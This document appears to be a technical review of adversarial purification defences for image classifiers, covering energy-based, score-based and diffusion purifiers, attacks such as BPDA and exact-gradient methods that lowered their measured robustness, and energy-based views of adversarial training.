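Ten steps did nothing for the undefended classifier. After 1,500 steps it labelled 78.9% of attacked images correctly, at a cost of 11 points of clean accuracy, which is the price of partly forgetting the class. The same number of steps helped JEM much less and cost it more clean accuracy. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu blame the unstable chains of the older models. (They tested those two on only 1,000 images at 1,500 steps.)

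Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows about the purifier. The main test combined BPDA with EOT, and each attack step averaged the gradient over 15 chains and moved each colour value by 2/255. When the average prediction of the 15 chains was wrong, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu checked it with 150 chains and counted the attack as a success only if the 150-chain prediction was also wrong.

The attack took up to 50 such steps from each of five random starts, on all 10,000 test images. Accuracy fell to 54.9%, from 78.9% when the attacker ignored the purifier.

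For comparison, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu list 45.8% for Mądry's adversarially trained network, 56.4% for a later variant of adversarial training and 62.5% for one that also used extra unlabelled images. The comparison favours the purifier, because the attacks on those three networks used exact gradients, while BPDA treated the purifier's 1,500 random steps as if they did nothing. The loss of clean accuracy suggests that these steps often moved the image some distance. A longer chain may therefore strengthen the defence but also make this attack a weaker test of it.

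The defence did relatively better under ℓ2 attacks, where it was more robust than the network trained with extra images. Both adversarially trained networks in that comparison had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and the energy-based model against none.

On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, the defence kept 67.6% accuracy under attack and 92.2% on clean images, compared with 50.4% and 89.6% for standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was 26.1%, about the same as adversarial training's 25.5%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 51.7% compared with 59.6%. The classifier depends more on fine details when there are a hundred classes, and Hill, Mitchell and Zhu suggest that chains that preserve these details better would help.

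### Chains of medium length

In training without restarts, the stored chains gradually lose variety and image quality, and a store of a few thousand images cannot represent a large dataset such as ImageNet. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *EBM Life Cycle* that the earlier models stayed stable for 100,000 steps or more, while the defence needed fewer than 2,000. They therefore trained a model whose chains only had to stay realistic for about that long.

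Their method restarts chains again, but from realistic images instead of noise. The starting images came from a generator, a separate network that had already learned to produce pictures, though real photographs also work. The restart rate sets the average chain length. If each update runs K steps and the defence needs K_def, the probability of a restart is

p = K / K_def.

Each update runs 100 steps, so each chain restarts with a probability of 5% per update to reach the target average of 2,000 steps. The team also lowered the learning rate in stages, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. When they left it high, images deteriorated within 1,500 steps even though chains restarted from realistic images.

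On CIFAR-10, the new model scored 56.7% under BPDA with EOT at 8/255, slightly above the 54.9% from 2020, while clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 79%. The paper lists 1,500 Langevin steps for this test in its text but 2,000 in its table of settings. The attack averaged each gradient over 48 chains instead of 15, but the team ran it on only 5,000 images, leaving a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The gain in robustness is therefore small and uncertain. The main advance was that the training method worked on much larger images.

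Hill and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, placing it in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. They used 200 Langevin steps and limited the attack's perturbations to 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The system correctly classified 68.4% of clean images and 41.8% of attacked ones. They described these results as comparable to adversarial training, though below the best adversarially trained models.

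Hill and colleagues then repeated the ImageNet attack on 1,600 images, with 200 attack steps instead of 50 and 32 chains per gradient instead of 16. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, to 38%. They call this consistent with the first result, but the smaller sample would not easily explain a drop that large, so the extra computation probably did make the attack stronger.

Training also benefits from more sampling. In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2023) trained five energy-based models on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of Langevin steps per update. The models trained with more steps purified inputs better and made the classifier's confidence scores more accurate. They wanted to know whether faster sampling on future quantum computers would be worthwhile. They expect a fully converged model to need at least tens of thousands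 of steps, even for small images.

### Denoising in a few steps

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, considered more than a thousand steps per image impractical. Because purification uses only the gradient of log p(x), they replaced the energy network with a score network, which estimates that gradient directly. The gradient, called the score, equals −∇ₓE(x) and gives the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. Maximum-likelihood training fits the energy and derives the gradient from it, and a small error in the energy can mean a large error in the gradient.

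The training needs no sampling. It adds random noise of standard deviation σ to a real image x to get a noisy copy x̃, and minimises

(1/2σ⁴) · ‖ x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x ‖²,

where s is the score network's output. The loss is zero if a step of size σ² along the score leads from the noisy copy back to the original. The network thus learns to remove noise, at 232 noise levels in the CIFAR-10 version.

Purification starts by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the possibly attacked image, on a colour scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times the largest change an attacker can make to any value at 8/255. The noise is meant to drown out the attack and to give the network the kind of input it was trained on. The image then follows the score for a few steps with no further randomness:

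xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ s(xₜ₋₁).

The defence chooses the step size α afresh each time. It makes a tiny trial step of size δ to a point x′ and measures how much the score shrinks on the way. A score that shrinks quickly indicates that little noise is left, so the step should be short. The formula is

α = λδ / (1 − s(x)·s(x′)/‖s(x)‖²),

with λ = 0.05, which aims to reduce the score by 5% per step. The system repeats the whole procedure ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's outputs.

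Yoon and colleagues tested the defence with and without the initial noise. Their CIFAR-10 results at ℓ∞ 8/255 were as follows, in per cent.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.14 | 90.60 |
| PGD on the classifier | Classifier only | 80.24 | – |
| BPDA, 40 steps | Classifier and purifier | 70.01 | 76.87 |
| Joint attack, score | Classifier and purifier | 70.61 | 80.81 |
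| Joint attack, full | Classifier and purifier | 78.39 | 80.58 |
| SPSA | Outputs of the whole system | 80.80 | 47.6 |

Against the noisy version, the three attacks that use the purifier also used EOT with 15 noise draws. The joint attacks combine the classifier's gradient with a second direction. The first uses the score itself, so that the purifier treats the attacked image as already clean and changes it little. The second uses the difference between the purified image and the original. SPSA estimates a gradient without using the networks' own gradients, by changing the image at random in 1,280 ways and comparing the outputs.

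The 70.01% was higher than the 54.9% for Hill, Mitchell and Zhu's defence and the 64.08% that Yoon and colleagues list for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. On CIFAR-100, the defence scored 39.72% under BPDA with EOT, compared with 26.10% for the 1,500-step defence, and its clean accuracy was nine points higher.

In the column without noise, SPSA beat every attack that used the networks' gradients, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. The 76.87% under BPDA is therefore far too high. With noise added, SPSA became the weakest attack in the table, but this is weak evidence about the defence, because SPSA compares outputs for slightly different images and fresh noise in every output makes the comparison less reliable.

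An attacker's knowledge of the purifier matters most when the noise is weak. At a standard deviation of 0.05, the defence kept 66.94% accuracy against PGD on the classifier alone and 6.08% against BPDA with EOT. At 0.10 the figures were 87.13% and 41.06%. Beyond 0.25, more noise no longer improved accuracy under BPDA, while clean accuracy fell to 77.41% at 0.40. (This comparison comes from an appendix, which also gives 83.93% for PGD on the classifier at a noise level of 0.25, where the main results have 80.24%.)

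Yoon and colleagues tried to recover the lost clean accuracy by detecting attacks first. Attacked images usually had a longer score vector than clean ones, so the system added the full noise of 0.25 when the vector's length was above a threshold and 0.05 when it was below. Clean accuracy rose to 95.74%, and accuracy under BPDA and EOT was 69.85%. But an attacker who keeps the score vector below the threshold faces only the weak noise, and accuracy under BPDA at that noise level had been 6.08%. The joint attack on the score pushes towards a shorter vector, and they noticed that joint attacks did not follow the usual pattern. They give no result for a joint attack on the version with detection.

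They also claim certified robustness, a guarantee that no change below a certain ℓ2 length alters the prediction. For a classifier that votes over copies of an image with added noise, the guaranteed length is

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ],

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common predictions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The team estimated these probabilities from 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images, so their certificates are approximate. They also cover much smaller changes than the attacks above. A change of 8/255 to every colour value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. To guarantee safety at that length with σ = 0.25, the classifier could be wrong on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion.

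In 2022, Hill and colleagues tried to purify images by running Langevin steps directly on the input, using a pretrained score network at its lowest noise level. Clean accuracy collapsed before any useful robustness appeared. They present this as contrary to the 2021 report, but they left out that report's large initial noise and the noise-free steps that followed. Their result still suggests that a good estimate of the score isn't enough to make long chains stable.

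### The attacks left untried

None of the three defence papers reports a result for an attacker with exact gradients through the purifier. These gradients exist because each Langevin step is a differentiable function of the image once the random noise is fixed, so the chain rule connects the classifier's loss to the original input. But each step already contains a gradient of the energy, so the attacker has to differentiate that gradient again at each of the 1,500 steps, and either store the intermediate results or recompute them.

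Even the attack that needed less computation was slow to run on the available hardware. Classifying one image with 150 chains takes 225,000 Langevin steps, and 50 attack steps with 15 chains take more than a million. One evaluation of the CIFAR-10 test set took Hill, Mitchell and Zhu about two and a half days on four graphics cards, so they varied the attack's settings only on a sample of 1,000 images. On that sample, an attack of 1,000 steps with 20 chains per gradient achieved most of its successes within the first 50 steps, and using more than 20 to 30 chains did not make the attack more successful. This is good evidence that adding steps or chains to the same attack would not have lowered the 54.9% by much, but it doesn't test the assumption that the purifier leaves the image unchanged.

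The score-based defence takes only a few steps, so the computation required is a weaker reason for omitting exact-gradient results. Yoon and colleagues list the exact-gradient attack and give its formula, but report no result for it. Their BPDA attack had not reached full strength either, as the defence's accuracy kept falling when they used more noise draws per gradient. It was 76.46% with one draw, 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50, the most they tried.

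## What stronger attacks did to the cleaning defences, 2022–2026

In 2022, outside researchers attacked Yoon and colleagues' score-based purifier with gradients computed through the whole defence. Nobody published such an attack on the 1,500-step energy-based purifier until 2026, mainly because its long chains need so much memory. Measured robustness was far lower under both attacks than in the original tests, although the 2026 attack used a retrained model.

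### The score-based purifier re-tested

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that do extra iterative computation on each test image. Some clean the image, while others adjust the classifier's weights or activations. The nine included the score-based purifier but not the energy-based defence of Hill, Mitchell and Zhu.

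Yoon and colleagues based their headline figure on BPDA, which ignores the purifier when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues pointed out that this was unnecessary, because the defence consists only of passes through the score network and the classifier, which ordinary software can differentiate. They used APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its own step size, and averaged each gradient over 200 draws of the defence's random noise, compared with 15 in the original attack. Their gradients omitted only the formula the defence uses to pick its step size, and including it did not make the attack stronger.

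A stronger attack reduced the accuracy of Yoon and colleagues' defence to 33.7% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 8/255. Croce and colleagues give the originally claimed accuracy as 69.71%, slightly below the 70.01% in Yoon and colleagues' main results. The new attack took only ten steps, so the defence's true accuracy under attack may be lower than 33.7%.

They compared each defence with the same classifier left undefended. Yoon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, which scores 0.0% under attack, so the purifier provides some protection. But it multiplies the computing time by 176 and still does worse than Mądry's adversarially trained network, which RobustBench lists at 44.04%. Five of the nine defences used a classifier that was already robust. None of the five improved on it, and four made it worse.

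One of the five changes the image to make the classifier more confident in whatever class it already predicts. Its paper reported 79.2% accuracy under attack. But raising confidence in a prediction does not correct it, and under an attack that used only the predicted labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. The defence had only made the loss too flat for other attacks to follow.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

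By then, researchers had begun to replace score-based purifiers with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images in many small denoising steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds a chosen amount of noise to the image and then runs the denoising steps to recover a clean one. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 89.02% on clean images. To save memory, the attack used in that evaluation computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process and in practice gives only approximate gradients.

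Kang, Song and Li (2023) designed a stronger attack, *DiffAttack*, to address the problem that the classifier's gradient can vanish or explode as it travels back through hundreds of network passes. The attack adds a loss at intermediate steps, which pushes each partly denoised image away from the image at the same noise level in the noising process. It also saves memory by recomputing parts of the computation when needed. DiffPure's reported accuracy fell to 46.88%.

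### Exact gradients at constant memory

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked both kinds of purifier with exact gradients. (Yuan Du is not the Du who built the 2019 energy model with Mordatch, but Mitch Hill is the Hill who helped design the 1,500-step defence.)

The obstacle was memory, because software that computes a gradient normally keeps the output of every network layer until it has worked backwards through that layer. A purifier runs its network again at every step, so the memory needed grows with the number of steps. For a single CIFAR-10 image, the standard method ran out of memory on the team's graphics card beyond 150 Langevin steps.

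Du and colleagues used a technique called gradient checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forward. At each step k, save only the image xₖ and the random noise zₖ, and discard the layer outputs.
2. Classify the final image, then compute the loss L and its gradient with respect to that image.
3. Go back one step. Load the saved image and noise, recompute this one step, and use its derivatives to carry the gradient back.
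4. Discard the layer outputs again and continue until the gradient reaches the original input.

The third operation is the chain rule,

∂L/∂xₖ = Jₖᵀ · ∂L/∂xₖ₊₁,

where the Jacobian Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the image after step k with respect to the image before it. Saving the noise matters because the recomputed step must match the original one. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the team checked that it agreed with the standard method to within about one part in a million.

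The graphics card holds the layer outputs of only one step at a time, however long the chain is. The saved images accumulate, but 1,500 CIFAR-10 images take up about 18 megabytes at four bytes per value, and the team moved them to the computer's main memory. The attack takes roughly twice as long because the attacker computes every step twice.

Kang and colleagues had already used this kind of recomputation in their 2023 attack, DiffAttack. Du and colleagues object that its extra loss replaces the true gradient of the classification loss, and that it still relies on the adjoint method when attacking DiffPure.

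### Why they purified each image 50 times

If the evaluator checks a randomized purifier's label after each of 100 attack steps and stops at the first mistake, the attacker gets 100 chances to benefit from an unlucky purification. Du and colleagues therefore saved the attacked image from the end of the attack, or the one with the highest loss, and scored it separately by averaging the classifier's logits over 50 fresh purifications, much as Hill, Mitchell and Zhu had done with 150 chains.

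In one test, the same 60 images were attacked three times, with a diffusion model as the purifier. With one purification per image, accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%, with a standard deviation of 5.36 percentage points. With 50 purifications per image, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%, with a standard deviation of 1.67 points.

Averaging makes each image's result follow the majority of its runs. This raises measured accuracy when an attack succeeds only occasionally and lowers it when the attack usually succeeds. When Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and scored its images this way, the diffusion purifier's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%. Some of the published attack successes were therefore probably unlucky runs for the purifier.

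The next table compares five ways of computing the gradient when attacking this defence, all at ℓ∞ 8/255 and scored with 50 purifications. The adjoint test used 100 images and the others used 510.

| Gradient used by the attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 93.33% | 91.67% |
| BPDA with the identity | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| DiffAttack | 93.33% | 61.57% |
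| Gradient through a simplified denoising process | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| Exact gradient | 93.33% | 41.76% |

The same defence looks almost unbreakable or fairly weak depending on which gradient the attack uses. The simplified process is a reasonable compromise, since it takes about 4 minutes per image instead of 18 and comes within nine points of the exact attack.

### What the exact attacks found

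The main experiments used 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The undefended classifier labels 95.10% of them correctly. The PGD attack took 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. One such experiment on the energy-based defence took four and a half days.

| Purifier | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255, BPDA | ℓ∞ 8/255, exact | ℓ2 0.5, BPDA | ℓ2 0.5, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, 1,500 steps | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |
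| Diffusion, continuous time (DiffPure) | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |

Under the exact ℓ∞ attack, the energy-based defence classified only 31 of the 510 images correctly. An attack with APGD instead of PGD gave the same 6.08%. With so few images, the margin of error is about two points for this figure and four for those near 42%. (The 41.76% that appears twice is a coincidence, 213 images in each case.)

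At an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the energy-based purifier's 41.76% accuracy is close to the 40.5% that JEM kept under AutoAttack without purification. DiffPure does about as well as the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, which average 76.36% at that limit. Its ℓ∞ result, though, is slightly below that of Mądry's 2017 network.

Diffusion purifiers are still somewhat robust to these attacks, and their robustness depends on what the model has learned. When Du and colleagues trained the discrete model on photographs of food instead, clean accuracy stayed at 82.75%, but accuracy under the exact ℓ∞ attack fell to 7.65%. A model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, kept 37.89%, about as much as the original. All three models add noise, so the noise alone cannot explain the protection.

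The team tested DiffPure with two classifiers on 100 ImageNet images at ℓ∞ 4/255. Accuracy was 22% and 34%, compared with the 40.93% and 44.39% reported in the DiffPure paper.

### Why the smooth activations matter

Du and colleagues compare the 6.08% with the 54.9% that Hill, Mitchell and Zhu measured in 2020, but the two figures come from different energy models. The 2020 network used leaky ReLU as its activation function, the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Leaky ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small number, here 0.05. Du and colleagues trained a new network with the same structure but a smooth activation function. Without this change, their exact attack would have been the same as BPDA.

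The reason is in the derivative of a single Langevin step. With step size η, the step is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) ∇E(xₖ) + η zₖ.

Differentiating with respect to xₖ, with the noise held fixed, gives

Jₖ = I − (η²/2) H(xₖ),

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The gradient that reaches the attacker is the classifier's gradient at the purified image multiplied by all 1,500 of these matrices.

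A network built from linear layers and leaky ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the energy is E(x) = a·x + b, with constant a and b. The energy gradient there is a, so H is zero. H is undefined only on the boundaries between regions, and a chain with random noise has no chance of landing on one. Every Jₖ is therefore the identity, and so is the product of all 1,500. The exact gradient is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which is what BPDA with the identity uses.

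The 2020 attack on the original model therefore already used exact gradients. They helped little because a derivative describes only the effect of changes to the image that are too small to move the chain across a boundary. A change of 8/255 can cross many boundaries, and the energy gradient jumps at each one.

Suppose, for example, that the energy is E(x) = |x| and each noise-free step moves x by 0.02 towards zero. Two inputs at 0.03 and −0.03 move to 0.01 and −0.01. The derivative of the step is 1 at both inputs, which suggests that they should stay 0.06 apart, but the distance shrinks to 0.02. The purifier's whole effect comes from the jump in the energy gradient at zero, which the derivative at the inputs does not capture. Athalye and colleagues had warned about steps like rounding, which have no usable derivative. The energy gradient of a piecewise linear network is such a step, since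 it is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

The smooth replacement is

(1 − a)u + a√(u² + e²) − ae, with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01,

where u is the neuron's input. Its slope rises from 0.02 for strongly negative inputs to 1 for strongly positive ones. Away from zero it is nearly the same as a leaky ReLU, but within about 0.01 of zero it bends gradually. Its second derivative is 49 at zero and about 0.05 at an input of 0.1. H is then no longer zero, and the exact gradient contains information about the purifier that BPDA leaves out. On this model, accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% with exact gradients. Because both figures come from the same model and the same images, this comparison is more reliable than the one with 54.9%.

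Du and colleagues also suggest that gradients shrink as they pass through several layers with a slope of 0.05. This can't explain why the new model is easier to attack, because its smallest slope is 0.02.

### Is the original model equally weak?

Du and colleagues attacked the original model only with BPDA, and it kept 53.5% accuracy. They do not report testing it on the images that had fooled the smooth model, although this would have taken far less computation than the attack itself. Croce and colleagues list such a transfer test first in their recommendations. Du and colleagues could also have kept the original weights and used the smooth activation function only to compute gradients, which is BPDA with a better approximation than the identity. They leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

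The two models behaved alike in the tests the team ran on both. Under BPDA with an adaptive step size, the original's accuracy was 53.5% and the smooth version's was 55.1%. Their clean accuracies were 81.12% and 84.51%. The activation functions are also nearly the same shape, so smoothing is unlikely to have created the weakness. The original defence's robust accuracy is therefore probably far below 54.9%, but the 6.08% was not measured on it. The medium-length chains that Hill and colleagues trained in 2022 have no exact-gradient result either.

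### PurSAMERE

Two proposals from early 2026 avoid random noise at test time or fix it in advance. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, move each image towards a nearby peak of the data density, where they expect classifiers to be more reliable. They use a pretrained score network and measure how well it recognises noise added to an image x:

R(x; σ) = average over ξ of ‖ξ + σ s(x + σξ; σ)‖².

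Here ξ is standard random noise, σ is its strength and s is the score, which points towards more probable images. The error is small when the network correctly identifies the added noise. For small σ, Hoang and colleagues prove that

R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s(x)),

where d is the number of pixel values and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The second term is smallest where the score is zero, which is true at the peaks of the density but also at its low points and saddle points. The third term favours the peaks, because the score changes from pointing forwards to pointing backwards as one crosses a peak, which makes its derivative negative. In terms of energy, the method looks for the bottom of a nearby basin.

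The purifier reduces R over 232 noise levels, from strong to weak, and keeps the image within a set ℓ2 distance of the input. At each level it first takes a small step that increases the error, then computes the gradient at that point. This helps it avoid narrow dips in R, which may be errors of the score network. The random numbers used to estimate R are fixed, so the same image always gives the same result. An attacker can know these numbers and doesn't need to average over repeated runs.

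A second theorem states that the point with the lowest R approaches a density peak as σ goes to zero. It assumes that the score network is piecewise linear, that its output is the gradient of some function, and that this function has a single rounded peak in the region searched. The theorem does not establish that the classifier labels the peak correctly, or that an attacked photograph and its original lead to the same peak.

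With a search distance of 3, the defence kept 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of BPDA at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 85.68% on clean images. Under 200 steps, tested on 1,000 images, it kept 67.9%. With a search distance of 2, clean accuracy rose to 91.18%, but accuracy under the 20-step attack fell to 48.17%. The classifier had also been trained on purified images.

Hoang and colleagues used BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity in the backward pass instead of differentiating through it, because purification involves clipping and repeated optimisation. They took extra attack steps to make up for the approximation, but more steps do not correct a wrong gradient. The identity may be a poor approximation here. If the purifier really sends all nearby images to the same peak, small changes to the input hardly affect its output, so its Jacobian is close to zero rather than the identity.

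Their comparison with older defences has a related problem, because those defences had probably faced a much stronger attack than PurSAMERE did. They compare the 67.9% with 37.65% for Yoon and colleagues' purifier and 42.2% for DiffPure, both taken from another team's tests, and describe the attack in those tests as BPDA. But Du and colleagues measured 86.08% for DiffPure under BPDA with the identity and 41.76% with exact gradients, which is much closer to the 42.2%.

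### Lowering the classifier's own energy

The other proposal, from *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues, 2026), needs no generative model. The defence, ET3, uses the marginal energy E(x), which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits and can be computed from any classifier. It moves the incoming image one or two steps down the gradient of this energy, within a fixed ℓ2 distance and without adding noise, and then classifies it.

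The energy gradient is

∇E(x) = −Σ pₖ gₖ,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and gₖ is the gradient of its logit. A step down the energy therefore favours the classes that the model already considers likely. On an attacked image the wrong class usually has the highest probability, so the step could reinforce the mistake, much like the confidence-raising defence that Croce and colleagues re-tested. It corrects the mistake only if the true class's logit rises fast enough to overtake the wrong one.

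Mirza and colleagues prove that this happens, under two conditions, for a two-class classifier whose logits are linear functions of the image within the permitted distance. If the true class's logit is m lower than the other class's, its gradient must be more than exp(2m) times as long, and the permitted distance must be large enough for the true class's logit to catch up. The factor exp(2m) is about 7.4 for a gap of one logit and about 55 for a gap of two.

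These conditions are sufficient for the defence to work, but not necessary. The defender can't check them for a new image, because they depend on its true label. The theorem also doesn't rule out an attacker choosing an image that violates them. "Provable" in the title therefore doesn't mean that accuracy under attack is guaranteed.

Mirza and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet with an adversarially trained network at ℓ∞ 4/255. According to the paper's supplement, the defence raised accuracy from 35.40% to 46.20% when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker did know, accuracy was 37.70%, compared with 34.96% for the network alone. The gain thus fell from 10.8 points to 2.7, which is about as large as the margin of error on 1,000 images.

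Even the informed attacker used BPDA. The supplement argues that differentiating through the cleaning steps produces unstable gradients and memory problems, and that BPDA gives a more reliable signal. The memory argument is weak for a defence of one or two steps, since Du and colleagues differentiated through 1,500 steps. Mirza and colleagues took their attack from the 2022 re-tests, but Croce and colleagues recommended attacking the full defence directly where possible and using BPDA when gradients fail.

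The Jacobian argument also has a different result here. The network's logits are piecewise linear, but the log-sum-exp that combines them is curved. For two classes, a step of size α has the Jacobian

J = I + α p₁p₂ (g₁ − g₂)(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ,

leaving aside the limit on distance. BPDA with the identity omits the second term. This term is largest when the classifier is undecided between the two classes, and it acts in the direction that separates them. An exact attack would therefore have information that BPDA lacks, but nobody has reported whether it would remove the remaining gain.

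The team also applied ET3 to LLaVA, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. LLaVA processes images with the image encoder from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. The defence lowers an energy computed from those scores, and two steps add only 7.7% to LLaVA's running time. On 200 attacked samples from four tasks, the average score with an ordinary CLIP encoder rose from 0.9 to 16.7 against an attacker unaware of the defence, but only to 4.5 against one using BPDA. Adversarially trained encoders kept more of the gain under BPDA. The best of them scored 24.1 without the defence, 32.8 with it against an unaware attacker and 31.0 with it against BPDA.

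## Adversarial training seen as energy training, and the energy of attacked inputs, 2020–2024

Purifiers and the ET3 defence both move an incoming image towards lower energy. But some standard attacks also lower an image's marginal energy, so an ordinary classifier's energy function assigns the attacked image a higher probability than the original. This can happen because of the form of the classifier's loss, which also connects adversarial training with the training of energy-based models.

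### Two ways to raise the loss

The cross-entropy is the joint energy minus the marginal energy:

L(x,y) = −f(x)[y] + log Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) = E(x,y) − E(x).

The sum over classes includes the correct one, so the marginal energy always lies below the joint energy and the loss is positive. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, so it only has to raise this loss. It can lower the correct class's logit, which raises the joint energy, or raise the other logits, which lowers the marginal energy.

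The table continues the three-class example, in which the first class is correct. It compares two attacks that produce the same loss and the same wrong label.

| Logits | Joint energy | Marginal energy | Loss | Density relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −1), original | −2 | −2.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| (2, 6, −1), wrong logit raised | −2 | −6.02 | 4.02 | 47 |
| (−3.69, 0, −1), correct logit lowered | 3.69 | −0.33 | 4.02 | 0.16 |

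Under the model, one attacked image is 47 times as probable as the original, and the other is about a sixth as probable. Whether an attack raises or lowers an image's probability depends on the network's gradients.

Long attacks tend to lower the marginal energy. Once a wrong class j has nearly all the probability, E(x) is close to −f(x)[j], and the gradient of the loss is close to ∇f(x)[j] − ∇f(x)[y]. Further steps keep raising the logit of class j, which lowers E(x), even though the predicted label has already changed.

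### Adversarial training as energy training

Adversarially trained classifiers can generate recognisable images by starting from noise and following the gradient towards a chosen class, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) sought to explain this difference in terms of energy in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*. Energy-based training raises the energy of the model's own samples, while adversarial training finds images near real ones that have high joint energy and lowers that energy. Zhu and colleagues argue that both procedures flatten the energy around the data.

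Throughout 50 epochs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the average joint energy, and the weight update that followed lowered the joint energy of the attacked images again. The update's effect on the marginal energy, which the cross-entropy does not directly constrain, fluctuated around zero. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100.

The evidence for flattening is thinner. Zhu and colleagues plotted the joint energy around one photograph along two random directions. It was steep for an ordinary classifier and smoother for an adversarially trained one, though the lowest point still lay away from the photograph. They also computed a score on real images,

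½‖∇E(x,y)‖² − tr(∇²E(x,y)),

which is lower when the gradients of the joint energy fit the data distribution better. The average was 6.97 for the ordinary classifier, 2.83 for the adversarially trained one and 0.33 for JEM. In a network with ReLU-type activations, the second derivatives of a single logit are zero almost everywhere, so the score should mainly measure how steep the energy is at the photographs.

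By that measure JEM had the flattest energy of the three, yet it kept only 6.11% accuracy when Zhu and colleagues attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255. Mądry's adversarially trained network keeps about 46% at that limit. Flat energy at the original photograph is therefore not enough for robustness. Adversarial training also controls the difference between the two energies, which determines the label, at the worst points PGD can find around the photograph.

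Random noise can partly replace the attack in adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images, and with strong enough noise these networks could also generate recognisable cars, birds and ships. They describe noise as a "blind" adversarial direction, which has to be larger than an attack because it rarely points where the energy rises fastest. They also trained on the joint energy directly, a method that belongs with later attempts to combine robustness and generation.

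### Attacked images as negative samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, turned the resemblance into a derivation. Maximum-likelihood training of a joint energy model follows the gradient

∂f(x)[y]/∂θ − ⟨∂f(x̂)[ŷ]/∂θ⟩,

where x and y come from the data, and x̂ and ŷ are a negative sample, an image and label drawn from the model. Wang and colleagues added and subtracted the logit of the true label at the sampled image, which splits the expression inside the average into two parts:

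[ ∂f(x)[y]/∂θ − ∂f(x̂)[y]/∂θ ] + [ ∂f(x̂)[y]/∂θ − ∂f(x̂)[ŷ]/∂θ ].

When averaged over the predicted labels ŷ, the second bracket equals the gradient of log p(y | x̂). If x̂ is an attacked image, adversarial training takes exactly this step. It raises the energy of the attacked image paired with the label the network predicts, and lowers the energy of the same image paired with the correct label. If x̂ is the original image, the first bracket is zero and the second gives ordinary training.

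The first bracket pushes the correct class's logit to be equally high on both images. Standard adversarial training leaves this part out. TRADES, a 2019 variant, has a related term. It adds a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images to the loss on the clean image.

PGD also resembles the sampler. Written in terms of logits and without the sign function, a PGD step is

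x + α∇ log Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) − α∇f(x)[y],

and a Langevin step on the marginal energy has the same second term, with random noise in place of the third. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum-likelihood training. They also suggest that PGD is a practical substitute for Langevin sampling, since adversarial training is usually more stable than JEM's.

The "biased" samples differ greatly from those the derivation requires. It needs x̂ to follow the model's own distribution, whereas PGD starts from a photograph, stays within 8/255 of it and moves away from its label. Wang and colleagues give no bound on the resulting error, and the standard method also omits the first bracket. Their account makes it plausible that adversarially trained networks can generate images, but doesn't establish that they learn an accurate density.

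### Attacked images with unusually low energy

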